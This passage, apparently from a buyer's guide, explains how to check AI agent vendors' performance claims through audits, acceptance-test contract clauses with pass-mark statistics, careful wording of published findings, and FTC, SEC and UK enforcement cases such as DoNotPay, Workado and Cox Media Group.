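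Certificates are the easiest to misread. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing its AI, with responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. It doesn't include a success rate for any product. AIUC-1, a scheme for agents, combines a review of the company's controls with technical tests for problems such as data leaks and made-up answers. That is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but an agent could pass and still complete only half of the buyer's tasks. The buyer should ask for the full report behind a certificate and check which version of the agent the tests covered.

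Until recently, audits of AI companies were entirely voluntary. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information" from companies. A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, starting in 2028 (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Because the law concerns safety, buyers shouldn't expect these audits to show how often an agent finishes its work. The law also won't normally apply to a start-up that sells an agent built on another company's model.

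### Objections to audits

Most vendors that commission an audit choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please them. An auditor that takes no fee can still have such a reason. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it has close ties to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

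METR's record is a partial answer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR more access later that year. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. But the access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and METR acknowledged in November that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A legal duty to admit auditors would help, as would letting customers or an insurer choose them.

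Trade secrets are an obstacle to independent audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company's solution is to show it to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which is hard when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

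Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. Publishing evidence should be easier for most product claims than for research at an AI company, because the number of tickets, the share that people handled and the auditor's error count reveal almost nothing about how to build the agent. A vendor that advertises its success rate also has a weak case for calling that rate a trade secret.

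The last objection is cost. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, which would be absurd for a $500-a-month subscription, but METR was investigating a broad question, and an audit of a single figure can be much smaller. If two people each spend five minutes on each of 300 support tickets, the reading takes 50 hours, or $7,500 at $150 an hour. Checking that the list of tickets is complete might double that to $15,000. A vendor can pay once and show the result to every customer, or ten customers can split the bill at about $1,500 each. Either amount is small compared with a $200,000 contract that a buyer is about to sign because of that 70% figure.

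## Acting on the findings in contracts, news reports and law

A trial or an audit shows how well an agent worked on the dates it was tested. The vendor could replace the model a month after the buyer signs the contract, so the contract needs to state the claim the buyer tested and what happens if it stops being true.

### An acceptance test

In many software contracts, the written terms replace everything the salesperson said, so the buyer should copy the tested claim into the contract word for word. An acceptance test, which the agent has to pass before the main payment is due, then makes the claim enforceable. For an agent that handles refunds, the clause might read:

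> The buyer will draw 100 requests at random from those that arrive in the first four weeks. The agent passes if at least 87 end with the correct amount in the payment system and no help from anyone. Every request counts unless the buyer's own network failed. If the agent fails, the vendor may change it and take one more test on 100 new requests. If it fails again, the buyer may cancel and get back all fees except those for correct refunds.

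The pass mark is 87 even though the vendor promises 90%, because a product with a true success rate of 90% will often score a little lower by chance. If the tasks are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in 100 is C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100 − k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 100. Adding this up from k = 0 to k = 89 gives a 42% chance that such a product would fail if the pass mark were 90.

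| Pass mark out of 100 | A 90% agent fails | An 85% agent passes | An 80% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 42% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 87 | 12% | 35% | 5% |
| 85 | 4% | 57% | 13% |

These are the chances for a single test. With a pass mark of 87 and one retest, a 90% agent fails both tests only 1.5% of the time, and an 80% agent passes one of them 9% of the time. That is better for both sides than a single test with a pass mark of 85. But the contract has to limit the number of retests, because even a weak agent will eventually pass by luck. A buyer who cares about the difference between 85% and 90% needs a test with more than 100 tasks.

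### Payment, changes and records

Paying per finished task makes the vendor bear the cost of failed runs. At $2 a run, a finished task costs the buyer $2.22 if the agent succeeds 90% of the time and $3.33 if it succeeds 60% of the time. At a fixed price of $2.22 per finished task, the buyer still pays $2.22 if the success rate falls. But the vendor then gains by counting doubtful tasks as finished and by refusing hard ones. The contract should state who counts finished tasks, which tasks the agent may refuse, and how long the buyer has to reclaim the fee for a task that turns out to be wrong. If the agent issues a refund by mistake, the loss can be far more than the fee, so liability for damage needs a separate clause.

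The buyer should also hold back some of the money, perhaps a quarter, until the agent has passed the test and worked normally for three months. A refund guarantee is a poor substitute because the vendor may run out of cash, as Air AI's owners did. If a small vendor worries about getting paid, a neutral third party can hold the money.

The vendor should give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, scaffold, safeguards or fallback, even if the product's name stays the same. The buyer can then repeat the acceptance test on new tasks and leave without penalty if the agent fails. A vendor that updates its product every week won't agree to 30 days' notice each time. It may agree to give notice only of a new model, and to allow a retest whenever the buyer's monthly sample shows a drop in performance.

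The contract should give the buyer access to complete logs of every run, even after the contract ends. It should also require a monthly count of the tasks people helped with. That count should include help from contractors and suppliers' staff, because Presto's figures left out its off-site workers.

Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results. This is called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a researcher whose unflattering test of Oracle's database in the 1980s led Oracle to adopt one. A buyer who wants to warn others or show the results to an outside expert should have the clause removed.

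A small customer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. It can still choose a monthly plan, run its own acceptance test in the first month, and cancel if the agent fails.

### How to word a published finding

TweakTown wrote in its headline about Answer.AI's trial of Devin that the product "fails 85% of its assigned tasks". That figure counts three inconclusive results as failures, and the present tense makes the result sound permanent. "Devin completed 3 of 20 tasks for a research lab" would have been about as short and would still be true today.

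A finding lasts longer if it includes the version, the date and the conditions. With invented figures, a journalist might write:

> On 10 November 2026 we gave version 4.1 of the agent 20 refund requests, following the vendor's set-up guide. It paid the correct amount in 11 cases. The vendor said we should have connected our order database first. We did so, and on 18 November the agent paid the correct amount in 16 of 20 new requests.

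The first result is enough for a journalist to write "it often did not work for us", but "it does not work" is a claim about every customer. That claim needs more evidence, such as failures in many customers' accounts, the vendor's own records, or proof that the product lacks the part that is supposed to do the work. "Faked" and "fraud" also imply that someone at the company knew, which a failed test can't show.

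The journalist should send the vendor the tasks and logs and allow several working days for a reply. If the vendor's explanation can be tested, the journalist should test it on new tasks, in case the vendor has fixed only the ones it saw. If the vendor doesn't reply, the journalist should report that without treating it as an admission.

When a major new version comes out, the journalist can repeat the test and add a dated note at the top of the old article. People will keep finding the old article through search engines, and many won't check when it was written.

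### When disbelief was wrong

Doubting every claim about AI would also have led to many errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents produced their computer-checked proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted such progress in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

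Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but also underestimated progress. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. A buyer should therefore not pay in advance for a feature a vendor promises for next spring.

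Other reviews found smaller errors, or errors in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact (40%, against an actual 40.7%), but the one for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

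Most of these forecasts were about benchmarks, so they don't make a particular vendor's claim more believable. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But the record is a good reason for a journalist to write "no agent we tested had done this by November 2026" instead of "AI cannot do this".

### The duty to hold evidence

In the United States, a company must have evidence for an objective advertising claim before publishing it. The FTC calls this evidence a "reasonable basis", and a company that lacks it breaks the law even if the claim later proves true. The FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to sue, but a company can't escape liability by running its first test after the advertisement appears. This makes enforcement easier, because the FTC can ask what evidence the vendor had when it made the claim instead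 of proving that the agent fails.

The rule comes from cases about medicines. In 1972, the FTC ruled on Pfizer's claims that a sunburn product would numb nerves in burned skin. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, it decided that Pfizer needed support for such claims before making them. How much support a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, how easy the claim is to test, and what experts consider reasonable.

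The FTC has set a precise standard for some medical claims. It ordered Thompson Medical, which sold a pain-relief cream, to have at least two well-controlled, double-blind clinical studies before making certain claims, according to the appeal ruling *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C*. The FTC attached its policy statement on advertising evidence to its 1984 decision in that case.

AI agents have no such fixed standard. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that adequate evidence will probably have to include how the company tested and trained the model. The FTC's general factors already suggest that a vendor of office agents has little excuse for not testing at all, since a trial costs a few thousand dollars. If a vendor advertises that "tests prove" a 90% success rate, it needs tests that show that rate.

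### DoNotPay, Workado and Cox Media Group

DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and didn't hire lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC treated the comparison with a lawyer as unsubstantiated, so it didn't have to show how often the advice was wrong. It also alleged that two other claims were false or misleading. In letters to people who had commented on the case, the FTC explained that one was the claim that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address. The final order of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

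Workado advertised its program as "98 percent" accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, which is barely better than guessing if half of the texts are AI-written. Workado had said it developed the program with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The order requires Workado to keep evidence for its accuracy claims and email its customers about the settlement. The FTC listed no payment among the terms.

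Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold businesses a service called Active Listening. They claimed it used AI to pick up conversations from phones and other devices and target local advertising to the people speaking. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. A customer could have run advertisements for months without discovering this, because weak sales have many possible causes. Asking for a sample of the data would have been a better check.

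The FTC (2026) announced the final orders in August. Cox has to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. None of them admitted or denied the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). For 20 years they must keep the evidence behind their claims, along with any evidence that contradicts those claims, and hand it over within 10 days if the FTC asks. The same requirement would be a good term for a private contract, because it makes it harder for a vendor to discard its failed tests.

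### Other routes, including the UK

Investors can use securities law, which forbids false or misleading statements that matter to an investment. The SEC used it against Presto and Nate's founder. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement has said its lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Shareholders can also sue, but they generally have to prove that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that the statement caused their loss. Customers can't use securities law in this way, but they can read the documents that such cases make public.

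The National Advertising Division (2025), a self-regulatory body for US advertising, examined Microsoft's claims for its Copilot assistant. Microsoft had advertised that 67% to 75% of users said they were more productive. The division's parent organisation, BBB National Programs, reported that this showed a perception of productivity but was poor support for an objective claim. Microsoft discontinued other claims, including one that people finished everyday tasks 29% faster.

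In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit by iPhone buyers over features it had advertised for its Siri assistant, according to CTV News' *Apple agrees to US$250M settlement over AI Siri claims*. The missing features included carrying out actions inside apps. The settlement needed court approval, and Apple admitted no wrongdoing. AppleInsider's *Lawsuit over delayed Siri features reaches massive $250M settlement* puts the payment at $25 per device, rising to as much as $95 if few people claim. South Korea's National Pension Service has sued separately over shareholders' losses, International Business Times UK reported.

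The UK's advertising code similarly requires companies to have documentary proof of an objective claim before they publish it. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can tell a company to withdraw an advertisement but can't fine it. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. That power doesn't cover sales to businesses.

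But a business in England and Wales can itself sue the vendor. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a buyer who signed a contract because of the vendor's false statement can claim damages unless the vendor proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The vendor therefore has to produce its evidence, much as it would for the FTC. The buyer still has to show that the statement was false, which is one more reason to keep records of any trial of the agent. In the United States, only the government can enforce the FTC Act, so a buyer has to rely on the contract or other laws.

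### What enforcement achieves

Enforcement usually comes too late to help someone choose a product. Cox began selling Active Listening in 2023 and had largely stopped by mid-2024, two years before the final orders. The order against Air AI came about three years after the company began making the claims.

The cases also recover little money. The orders in the DoNotPay, Workado, Cox and Air AI cases require payments of about $1.17 million in total. The judgment against Air AI alone was for $18 million, but the court suspended most of it. Recoveries are small partly because companies run out of money, and partly because the US Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of recovering customers' money through the courts in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The FTC can still seek money when a company breaks certain rules, such as those on selling business opportunities.

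Most of the FTC's targets have been small. DLA Piper counted twelve FTC cases about exaggerated AI claims between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and seven of them involved business opportunities or coaching. This may be partly because small companies make the worst claims, since large companies have lawyers who check their advertisements. But Apple's case shows that large companies also advertise features they can't yet deliver.

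In March 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that the FTC had issued against Intuit through its in-house process. PPC Land notes that the ruling doesn't obviously affect settlements like Cox's, but companies may now be more willing to fight enforcement. Meanwhile, state attorneys general are using existing consumer law against companies that overstate what their AI products can do, with particular attention to products sold as replacements for licensed professionals, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

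The orders make repeating a false claim riskier, since each violation can cost up to $53,088. Nobody can easily measure how many other vendors have toned down their advertising as a result.

A misled customer shouldn't wait for a regulator to act. The customer should first save dated copies of the advertisement, the contract and the logs, because vendors often edit their websites after a complaint. The customer can then write to the vendor to ask for a refund and for the evidence it held when it made the claim. If the customer paid by card, the bank may be able to reverse the payment, but the deadline can be as short as a few months. A complaint to the FTC or a state attorney general is free and may help later buyers, even if the customer gets no money back.
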